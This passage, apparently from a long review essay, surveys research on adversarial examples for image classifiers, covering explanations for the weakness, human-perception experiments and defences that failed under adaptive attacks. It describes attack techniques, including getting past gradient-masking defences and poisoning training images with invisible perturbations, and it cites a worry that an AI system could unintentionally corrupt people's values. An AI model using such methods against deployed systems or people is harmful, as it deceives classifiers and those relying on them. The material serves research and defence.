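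Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the core assumption of the linear account, and they did refute its literal form. Their results count less against a looser form, in which a step along the initial gradient keeps raising the loss for some distance. Most of the gradient's entries can change while moving in the original direction still raises the loss, and the single-step attack does often work. Their results for adversarially trained networks are harder to reconcile with the linear account. Those networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input, so the networks that best resisted attack were also more linear. The most likely explanation is that a function's steepness matters more than its linearity, since a linear function can have a gentle slope.

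### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the perturbations change something real. They use "feature" for any function f that turns a picture x into a number, rescaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

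E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for every picture:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose f averages 0.2 on one class and −0.2 on the other, and a permitted perturbation can move it by 0.3. The feature helps on unaltered pictures, but under attack its average agreement with the label falls to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse it.

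The group also analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which the two classes follow bell curves with opposite averages. Invented numbers show the idea. Let measurement a average 1 for class +1, with a standard deviation of 1, and let measurement b average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Class −1 has the opposite averages. The differences in b are tiny but dependable, since its average lies two standard deviations from zero, against one for a. If a and b vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives:

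score = 1·a + 40·b

A typical member of class +1 scores 1 + 4 = 5. If an attacker lowers b by 0.2, the score falls to 1 − 4 = −3 and the classifier switches to class −1. Lowering a by the same amount only reduces the score from 5 to 4.8. A person who judges by a sees almost no difference after the change to b, but given the statistics of the data, the odds are about 400 to 1 that the altered input belongs to class −1. The classifier is easy to fool even though it makes the best possible use of its data.

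To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features matched the labels. They first trained an ordinary network. For each training photograph they chose a target class, altered the picture slightly until the network gave it the target label, and saved the altered picture under that label. The set looks mislabelled to a person, with dogs marked as frogs and ships marked as cats. They then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

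They made two versions of both CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a reduced ImageNet. In one, they chose the target class at random, so the visible content of a picture carried almost no information about its label. In the other, they used a fixed wrong target for each class, so the visible content consistently indicated a wrong label.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from reduced ImageNet |
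|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so a network trained only on pictures that looked mislabelled learned a good deal about real photographs, even when all the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. Seven years later, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

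Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer the same way. Two networks trained on similar data will find similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features for one network will often reverse them for the other. They trained networks of five designs on the fixed-label set, and adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

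A further experiment used an adversarially trained network to filter the training photographs. For each one, the group adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until the network's last internal layer gave the same response to both. The adjusted picture kept mainly what that network used from the original. An ordinary network trained on these pictures, without adversarial examples, was harder to fool than one trained on the originals, so the weakness depends partly on the data.

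The effect is limited, however. When Crawford and colleagues also repeated this experiment, training on the filtered pictures raised robust accuracy at ε = 3/255 from 3.7% to 42.2%, while full adversarial training reached 83.2%. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0% with the filtered pictures and 61.6% with adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on the filtered pictures had gone back to using non-robust features, probably because robust features are built partly from non-robust ones.

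This is the best evidence for step 2, but it changes what the step means. Networks use patterns that people ignore, and in that sense a network's idea of a frog differs from ours. But the patterns are real features of frogs, or at least of photographs of frogs, and they help the network classify pictures it has never seen. Ilyas and colleagues described adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because people decide which changes to a picture ought not to count. In their view, calling the patterns "brittle" does not mean that the network has malfunctioned.

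They also described non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, a claim that later evidence has weakened. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked each of 200 photographs through 270 different networks and averaged the resulting perturbations. A single perturbation looks like noise, but the averages contained recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a shark with light and dark reversed. People who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the right class out of twenty 80.7% of the time. These attacks work partly by cancelling the shark's outline, which would achieve little if the networks did not use it. But averaging keeps only what the networks share, so most of any one perturbation may still be patterns that people cannot recognise.

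### Mistakes peculiar to one network

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, several of which questioned how much the relabelling experiment had shown. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that altering a dog towards "frog" may also add a faint trace of robust, visible features. With random labels, nothing else in the picture outweighs that trace. He built ten features that he could prove to be robust and trained a simple linear classifier only on them. On ordinary photographs, it scored 23.5% after training on the random-label set, well above guessing, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-label set. Robust features therefore explain some of the 63.3% accuracy from random labels, and the 43.7% from fixed labels is more trustworthy.

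Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered photographs whose labels were all wrong, and it too did well on ordinary test pictures. He regarded the relabelling result as one case of a general ability to learn from another model's errors. Replying to the comments in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggested how this could happen. A half-trained model may call anything on a green background a frog, and a second model that learns from its mistakes will associate green with frogs, which is often correct. They argued that such learning works only if the errors follow patterns that hold for real photographs, which was their own thesis. The fixed-label experiment supports them because the wrong label depends only on the original class, so whatever the new network learned about ordinary photographs had to come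 from the perturbations.

The most direct challenge came from Preetum Nakkiran, then at Harvard and OpenAI. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit one network's private errors. He trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design as the target network f, and looked for a small change to the picture x that would lower this sum:

loss(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x, correct label)

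The search pushes the target network towards the wrong answer and the other ten towards the right one. At ε = 8/255, the examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8%. For the standard attack, which takes many small gradient steps within the same limit, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed wrong label. A network trained on his special examples scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs when marked against the true labels and 75.9% when marked against the shifted ones. It had learned to call dogs frogs, as a person who believed the labels would. With standard adversarial examples the two scores were 23.7% and 40.4%, so both the hidden and the visible patterns had some effect. When he limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value, the true-label score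 was the higher one, at 33.2% against 27.3%. How strongly a network relies on the hidden patterns over the visible ones thus depends on details of the attack.

Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Every picture is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The same network resisted perturbations after a single pass through the data. It had learned the right rule at first and lost its robustness while fitting the wrong labels.

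Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They had meant only that fixing the bugs would leave non-robust features in place, not that adversarial examples could never be bugs. Nakkiran agreed that the standard attack finds real features, and he pointed out an alarming consequence. Someone could make invisibly small changes to every training photograph, keep the correct labels, and produce a network that gives a chosen wrong answer, such as "bird" for a cat, 43.7% of the time.

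Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, and Crawford and colleagues measured how common each is. For every network they attacked, they trained four others of the same design from different random starting weights. They took the difference between the four networks' average output on the original picture and on its adversarial copy, and divided it by the usual difference in output between real pictures from the two classes. A result near 1 means the other networks' output also changes from one class to the other. A result near 0 means only the attacked network makes the mistake, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

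For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 was 64.3% at ε = 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones almost always change features that other networks also use. The bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to examples built by Nakkiran's method, and the network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time after the same changes.

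The two faults also respond to different remedies. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. It reduced the share of bugs at ε = 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It left the average perturbation needed to alter the features the networks share at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Crawford and colleagues warn that the two kinds of fault probably lie on a continuous scale and that their measure assumes networks trained from different starting weights end up much alike.

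### Small error rates in many dimensions

Adversarial examples may be ordinary errors that lie close to every picture because pictures have thousands of dimensions. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on a task with an exact answer, in which a network must classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. Networks made errors on fewer than one in ten million random points, yet most points lay very close to an error. This held even when the search for errors stayed on the spheres themselves.

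The reason is geometric. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to any equator. Suppose that all the errors form one cap around a pole and cover a ten-millionth of the surface. The edge of the cap is then only about 0.23 above the equator, so a typical point is about 0.23 from an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. A single cap keeps errors as far as possible from other points, so scattered errors would be closer still. In 150,528 dimensions, the number in a standard ImageNet picture, the distance from a typical point to an error would be about 0.013. Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for their task, which implies that a network can become much more robust on that task only by making fewer ordinary errors.

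Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, extended the argument to photographs with random noise. Suppose a picture has 150,528 values, the noise has standard deviation σ in each, and a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary of the correct region is roughly flat, it lies 2.33σ from the clean picture. The noise as a whole has a length of about 388σ (σ times the square root of 150,528), so a perturbation aimed straight at the boundary needs to be only about 0.6% as long as the noise. The group found that even networks trained on noisy pictures had many errors around most test images.

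On this view no special cause is needed, and step 2 gets no support. "Brittle" would describe any classifier with a small error rate and many inputs. But the geometry does not explain where the errors come from. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust solution to the sphere task that the networks had not found. After a modest amount of training, it makes almost no errors, natural or adversarial. The method links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41. Points on the inner sphere link to one another and points on the outer sphere link to nothing, even after a small perturbation.

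Adversarial errors also differ from ordinary ones. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes and could supply almost unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on pictures that people also find hard. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often blatant. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only changes that produced another picture the task could generate, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of those left lay near the true boundary. Training with random noise had a similar effect. So the network had learned nearly the right concept for pictures the task could generate, and most of its inexcusable errors lay in Shalizi's gaps.

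### Many features in few units

Another explanation, suggested by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in 2022, is that networks are vulnerable because the features they store overlap. A layer may need to represent more features than it has units. It can do so by giving each feature a direction across many units and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose that a real gibbon gives a reading of 1 for "gibbon", and that the direction for "gibbon" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. Raising each of those features by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading, half of what a real gibbon would add. The network would be easy to fool even if every feature were exactly the one its designers wanted.

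Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks. Changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness through adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only the second effect, which is weaker evidence because adversarial training alters many things at once and a drop in superposition might be a by-product.

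A later paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), proposes an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap in a network, and the overlaps determine which perturbations work, so networks trained on similar data should be vulnerable to similar perturbations. The paper's experiments used artificial settings that force a network to pack its features into fewer dimensions. They indicate that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

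If this account is right, transfer is weaker evidence of a shared foreign concept than it first appears, because networks with the right concepts could share the same interference. But interference alone does not explain the relabelling result, in which the patterns in a perturbation also help a new network recognise untouched photographs. The overlapping features would also have to be informative about the class.

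### How many images a network accepts as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) approached the question by studying which images a network classifies as a cat. They defined the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They found images in this set by starting with random static and changing the pixels along the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. Then they estimated how many dimensions the set has.

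Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the collected images along D perpendicular directions:

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If a set of images varies equally in 10 directions and not at all in the rest, its participation ratio is 10. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and the set for a standard network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, where a picture has 150,528 numbers, a standard network's sets had ratios above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. The ratio for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, was more than 135,000, and it was about the same for real captions as for a string of random letters.

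Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills so much of the space that every picture is close to it. In a simple model they treat the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid and calculate its average squared distance from a random image:

distance² ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. With D = 3,072 and a radius matched to a real network, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension.

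They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 ranged from zero to over 70%. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its sets had and the farther they lay from random images, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of the photographs. Almost all the images collected from the sets looked like static. Only the most robust networks produced a few that people could recognise, including a horse, a dog and a deer from sets with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

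The three researchers therefore call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". They argue that non-robust features don't explain everything, because robust networks shrink the whole set of images they accept and don't just ignore certain features. They also note that the linear account does not easily explain why attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step succeed more often than single-step attacks.

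The figure of 10 comes from photographs in a dataset, not from asking people which images they would call cats. People would also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and behind a lot of static, so the images they would call cats vary far more than the photographs do. The gap is real, since people do not see cats in pure static, but the study probably overstates its size.

The way the images were collected is also a problem. Each search starts from random static, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network is easy to push, the search ends almost where it began, and the collected images remain spread out like static. A high participation ratio may therefore partly be another measure of how easily small changes fool the network, in which case the correlation across the 18 networks is less independent evidence than it seems.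 Salvatore and colleagues did find that distances from real photographs followed the same pattern as distances from static, but that check addresses a different concern.

### How much of step 2 survives

Whether a network has learned the wrong concept depends partly on what counts as a concept. If a concept is the full set of things a label applies to, step 2 is correct. The bred images of 2014 and the static of 2026 both show that networks confidently apply labels to images that no person would accept as examples, and Salvatore and colleagues found this even in the most robust networks available. If a concept is whatever lets someone sort real pictures correctly, the evidence is mixed. The networks sort real pictures very well, and the work of Menn and colleagues indicates that they rely on recognisable outlines as well as patterns that people miss.

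The relabelling experiment supports the claim that a fooled network has learned a different concept, because stray errors could not teach a second network to recognise ordinary photographs. The other explanations (oversensitive sums, small error rates in many dimensions, overlapping features and Nakkiran's bugs) do not support this claim, because they could all apply to a network that had learned exactly what its designers meant. They justify only the weaker claim that the network makes rare errors which an attacker can find.

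Researchers can partly tell whether a given adversarial example exploits a bug or a real pattern in the data. If it stops working on freshly trained networks, or after being cropped and rotated slightly, it probably exploited a bug. An example that keeps working is harder to interpret, because it may exploit a real pattern or an interference that similar networks share. Crawford and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the size of the perturbation, so it makes little sense to ask which explanation is true of adversarial examples in general.

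The later evidence supports less than Goodfellow and colleagues claimed. Networks learn much of what people use, along with other predictive patterns that nobody trained them to ignore. Smoother training removes many of the bugs, but those patterns remain until someone specifies which changes to a picture should not matter. Adversarial training does this only for small changes to pixel values, and even there it has only partly worked.

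## Whether people can be fooled in the same way

The claim that a fooled network has learned a different concept depends on a comparison with people. The panda picture seems to show such a difference because a person still sees a panda in it, and the added perturbation looks like noise. If the same perturbation made people slightly more likely to answer "gibbon", it would contain a signal that people respond to as well, and the network would differ from them mainly in how much weight it gives that signal. Arguments that assume networks learn alien concepts would then be somewhat weaker.

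To show that people can be fooled in the same way, an experiment must find that their mistakes lean towards the label the attacker chose, more than they do under a control perturbation of the same size. Extra mistakes alone are not enough, because any noise makes a picture harder to read. The picture must also still show what it showed before, because if someone redraws a cat as a dog, a person who answers "dog" is right.

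That last condition requires somebody to decide what an altered picture shows. In most studies the researchers take the label of the original picture as correct and check that people with plenty of time still agree with it. By that standard nobody can fool a person with plenty of time, so the early experiments tested people under time pressure.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten ImageNet networks at once. They had added a layer to each network that blurs the picture roughly as the human eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns that cut off further viewing. They pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", to classify it. The perturbations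 were visible, with an ε of 32 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. As a control, the group flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

On cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate with the altered photographs than with the originals, but only 22 were less accurate than with the flipped control. Compared with the same control, 16 of 24 people were less accurate on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. If the alterations had no effect, about half of each group would be less accurate with them.

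The best figures for the average effect come from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Its first experiment has the same design, the same group sizes and several of the same researchers, so it probably reports the same data. The perturbations raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66), which psychologists call medium-sized.

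Elsayed and colleagues also ran a version in which neither answer was correct. For example, they might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. Participants chose the target more than half the time in all three groups, though the bias was significant only among quicker answers. If the alteration had only made the picture harder to recognise, people would have chosen at random.

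It is unclear how much extra viewing time helps people avoid being fooled. Elsayed and colleagues judged that their pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave about 50 other people unlimited time with the cat and dog pictures, the error rate was 13.5% for the altered pictures and 8.9% for the control. They conceded that such large perturbations may work partly by hiding details that people need.

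### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given a surprising answer for each picture and asked them to guess that answer. They recruited 1,800 people online across eight experiments. In the first, 200 people saw 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had bred and, for each one, chose between the machine's label and a random one. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and 98% of them did better than chance.

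The result held up in harder versions of the test. For 71% of the pictures, people tended to prefer the machine's first label to its second, such as "bagel" to "pretzel". When they had to choose among all 48 labels, the machine's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with 10.4% by chance. Asking people simply "What is this?" made little difference. People also did better than chance with television static, altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading texture.

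Some of these results are weaker than they sound. Zhou and Firestone often report the share of people who beat chance, and with 48 labels chance is about 2%, so someone who agreed with the machine on two of 48 pictures would count. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and pictures, and seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. In their own five experiments, they controlled which pictures and label options people saw, and agreement fell to near chance.

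Even taken at face value, the results of the guessing task are weak evidence about the panda. Nearly all the patterns in the task were visible, and Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture even if forced to choose. They attributed this to the limits of the eye, since a network receives exact numbers and a person sees the image on a screen. They also distinguished looking *like* something from looking *to be* it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier must choose the best match from a fixed list of labels. If they are right, part of the apparent gap between people and networks comes from the question the network has to answer.

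### Small changes and no time limit

The rest of the work by Veerabadran and colleagues is the test closest to the original finding. They used perturbations with ε between 2 and 16, the range common in attacks on networks, and let people look as long as they wanted. About 390 people took part in each of three main experiments. On each trial, a person saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose which looked more like a named class.

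In the most informative version, neither picture showed the class named in the question. Someone might see two copies of an omelette photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked in some blocks which looked more like a cat and in others which looked more like a truck. People's choices followed the question, whereas someone picking the cleaner or the more distorted picture would have chosen the same one both times. Another version paired the altered picture with a copy carrying a mirror image of the same perturbation, and a third compared a cat made more cat-like with a cat made less so.

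People leaned the way the networks predicted in all three, by 3 to 7 percentage points above an even split when averaged over the four perturbation sizes. The lean grew with ε but was already reliable at ε = 2, where the perturbation is hardly visible. At that size, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network that had played no part in making the pictures followed it on 85.3%. Someone who followed the perturbation on 4 trials in 100 and guessed on the rest would score 52%. To score 85.3%, they would have to follow it on about 71 and guess on the rest.

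So people do pick up the signal, but very faintly, and under conditions that favored detecting it. The question was odd enough that people could not answer it from the main content of the photograph. People made few errors, even at ε = 16, when the group asked them directly what single pictures showed.

The group thought the most likely explanation was that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. This fits the relabelling experiment, in which the patterns in perturbations helped a new network recognise real photographs. It also fits the finding that people strongly preferred pictures altered with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly, to pictures altered with convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations lined up better with edges in the photograph,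 and those networks relied somewhat more on shape. People can therefore perceive non-robust features to some extent, though they rarely act on them.

### Wormholes between categories

Perturbations affect people far more when the network that generates them has had adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine animal categories.

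Gaziv and colleagues measured a perturbation by its total length, as in the 2013 search, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On this measure, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They estimated that random changes of length up to 30 do not affect what people see. They then used networks to search within that limit for changes that would make the original category unrecognisable, and for changes that would produce a particular new one.

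Perturbations of length 30 designed with an adversarially trained network led people to abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were designed to produce a chosen category, people reported that category 60% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal. Gaziv and colleagues called the successful perturbations wormholes because each connects a picture to a very different category a short distance away.

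For people too, the direction of a change can matter much more than its size, the same property that made the 2013 result on networks so striking. But wormhole perturbations are visible, and they may not fool anyone. Results were much the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds, so the new category does not seem to depend on haste. The method also worked on pictures that began as random noise, where people reported the target 70% of the time. Someone who sees a faint dog in what used to be static and answers "dog" has made no obvious mistake. More likely, a small, well-chosen change can alter what a picture shows, and the boundaries between human categories lie closer to ordinary photographs than researchers had assumed.

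Gaziv and colleagues tested mainly one network design, and they do not know whether every picture has a wormhole nearby or whether the same wormholes work on everyone. They regard their rates as lower bounds, since a network that resembled people more closely might find smaller changes that have the same effect.

The experiments are easier to compare on one scale. A length of 30 spread over 150,528 pixel values is an average change of about 0.077 per value, or 20 steps out of 255.

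| Who judged the pictures | Change per pixel value, in steps out of 255 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, in the 2013 search | 1.7 on average | Chosen wrong label every time |
| A network that did not help make the pictures (Veerabadran and colleagues) | at most 2 | Followed the change on 85.3% of trials (guessing: 50%) |
| People with no time limit, same task | at most 2 | Followed it on 52% of trials |
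| People shown a picture for 63–71 milliseconds (Veerabadran and colleagues) | at most 32 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the control |
| People, perturbations from an ordinary network (Gaziv and colleagues) | about 20 on average | Almost no effect |
| People, perturbations from an adversarially trained network (Gaziv and colleagues) | about 20 on average | 60% reported the chosen category (guessing: 11%) |

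The table gives only a rough comparison because the tasks differ. An ordinary network changes its answer at one or two steps. People need roughly ten times as much change, and it has to be in a direction found by a more human-like network. Adversarially trained networks are much closer to people. Gaziv and colleagues found that people needed about twice as much change as those networks did.

### Studies since 2025

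Recent work mostly supports the view that the gap depends on the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks that succeeded against a robust model within the standard limit of 8/255. Some of the altered pictures also looked like something else to people. Most viewers took an altered house for a road, as the model did, and an altered sea for a mountain. The usual scoring counts both as failures of the model. The note reports that this happened "not infrequently", which is too vague to compare with the rates above, but measured robust accuracy may therefore somewhat understate how well the best models match people.

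*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes networks trained to classify pictures while matching activity in the human visual cortex. This training made them harder to fool, and the effect was larger when the activity came from regions later in the visual pathway. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used networks to predict activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found brain-like directions of sensitivity in adversarially trained networks but not in standard ones. How such perturbations affect the brain itself is still unknown.

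However, robust networks still differ from people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews mixed evidence on how much, including findings that their patterns of error differ from ours. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) looks at the opposite failure, in which an attacker changes a picture a great deal and the network keeps its original answer. It is an open question whether resistance to small perturbations helps against this failure.

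### Weak points in human value judgements

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, raised a broader possibility before most of these experiments in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He argued that learning systems are prone to adversarial examples and to failure in unfamiliar situations. He saw no reason why human "value functions", meaning whatever in a person's mind rates outcomes as better or worse, should be exempt. He worried that even an AI system that tried to serve people could unintentionally corrupt their values. In later online discussion, people have cited the wormhole result in support of the same idea.

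The argument is by analogy. Evolution and experience shaped people's judgements in a limited range of situations, and nothing corrected the judgements they would make outside it. A search through enough strange situations should therefore find some that people rate badly wrong. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it, because they were about cats, trucks and spiders. Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make him look more or less trustworthy, and Veerabadran and colleagues list that as an open question. Even a positive result would concern a first impression of a face, which is quite different from a considered view of what is good.

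Questions about values also lack the obvious right answer that there is to whether a picture shows a cat. If a person's own judgement is the standard for his values, it is hard to say what a mistaken judgement would be. One reply is to compare a person's quick reaction with what he would conclude after time, information and discussion, much as Elsayed and colleagues compared a glance with a long look. That works only if reflection leads to stable conclusions, and a very persuasive bad argument could mislead careful reasoning as a perturbation can mislead a glance.

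Unlike image classifiers, people can reason carefully, notice that a case is strange and distrust their first reaction. The experiments give only limited evidence of how well this check works. People with unlimited time usually still chose the right label when an ordinary network had designed the perturbation. Extra viewing time did not protect them from wormholes, but the longest exposure was 800 milliseconds, far too short for deliberation.

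An attacker would also need a way to find the weak points. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement, so every attack described here used a network as a stand-in, and the results depended heavily on which network it was. Finding weak points in human values would similarly require a good model of those values. A learned reward model, trained on human judgements to score outcomes, is an attempt to build one. Some errors will be the model's alone, and more human labels could correct them. If Dai is right, the model will share other errors with the people who supplied the labels, and adversarial training would not fix those because the labels would be wrong too.

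## Whether the weakness faded as systems improved

Step 3 of the argument is a prediction that better systems will keep the flaw. Nobody could check it in 2014, but image classifiers have since become far more accurate, and many researchers have tried to protect them.

Greater accuracy alone did not remove the weakness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with a standard set of attacks, includes one undefended network for comparison. That network correctly labels 94.78% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, but 0% once an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the usual limit for this dataset. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best undefended networks now reach 99.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) reports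 that attackers who know a network's weights could generally break undefended image classifiers completely, whatever their size. Any gain in robustness has therefore come from deliberate defences.

### Defences that failed once attackers knew of them

In 2017 the OpenAI researchers warned that a defence may only hide a network's mistakes from an attacker who follows gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) measured how often this happened in nine defences from papers accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly.

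Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network sees the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker who follows it goes nowhere. But the rounded picture still looks much like the original. The attacker can run the picture through the rounding step as usual and then, when computing the gradient, pretend that the step did nothing:

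gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

Here g is the rounding operation and f is the network. The estimate is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is good enough to find an adversarial example.

Other defences changed the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient changed each time. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient for many random versions and followed the average. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5% and 9% for two more. The seventh, which protected a handwritten-digit classifier, kept 55%. Some of the seven were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences without it.

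The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed the better known one in 2017, and it still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under the new attacks. The other classified 15% correctly against perturbations half as large.

Combining several weak defences also gave little more protection than using each one separately, according to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), because an attacker who knew about all of them could design a single perturbation to get past the whole set.

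Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from the three main machine learning conferences and got past all of them. Most gave no protection at all. The group chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't measure how often defences fail in general, but they reported every defence they chose.

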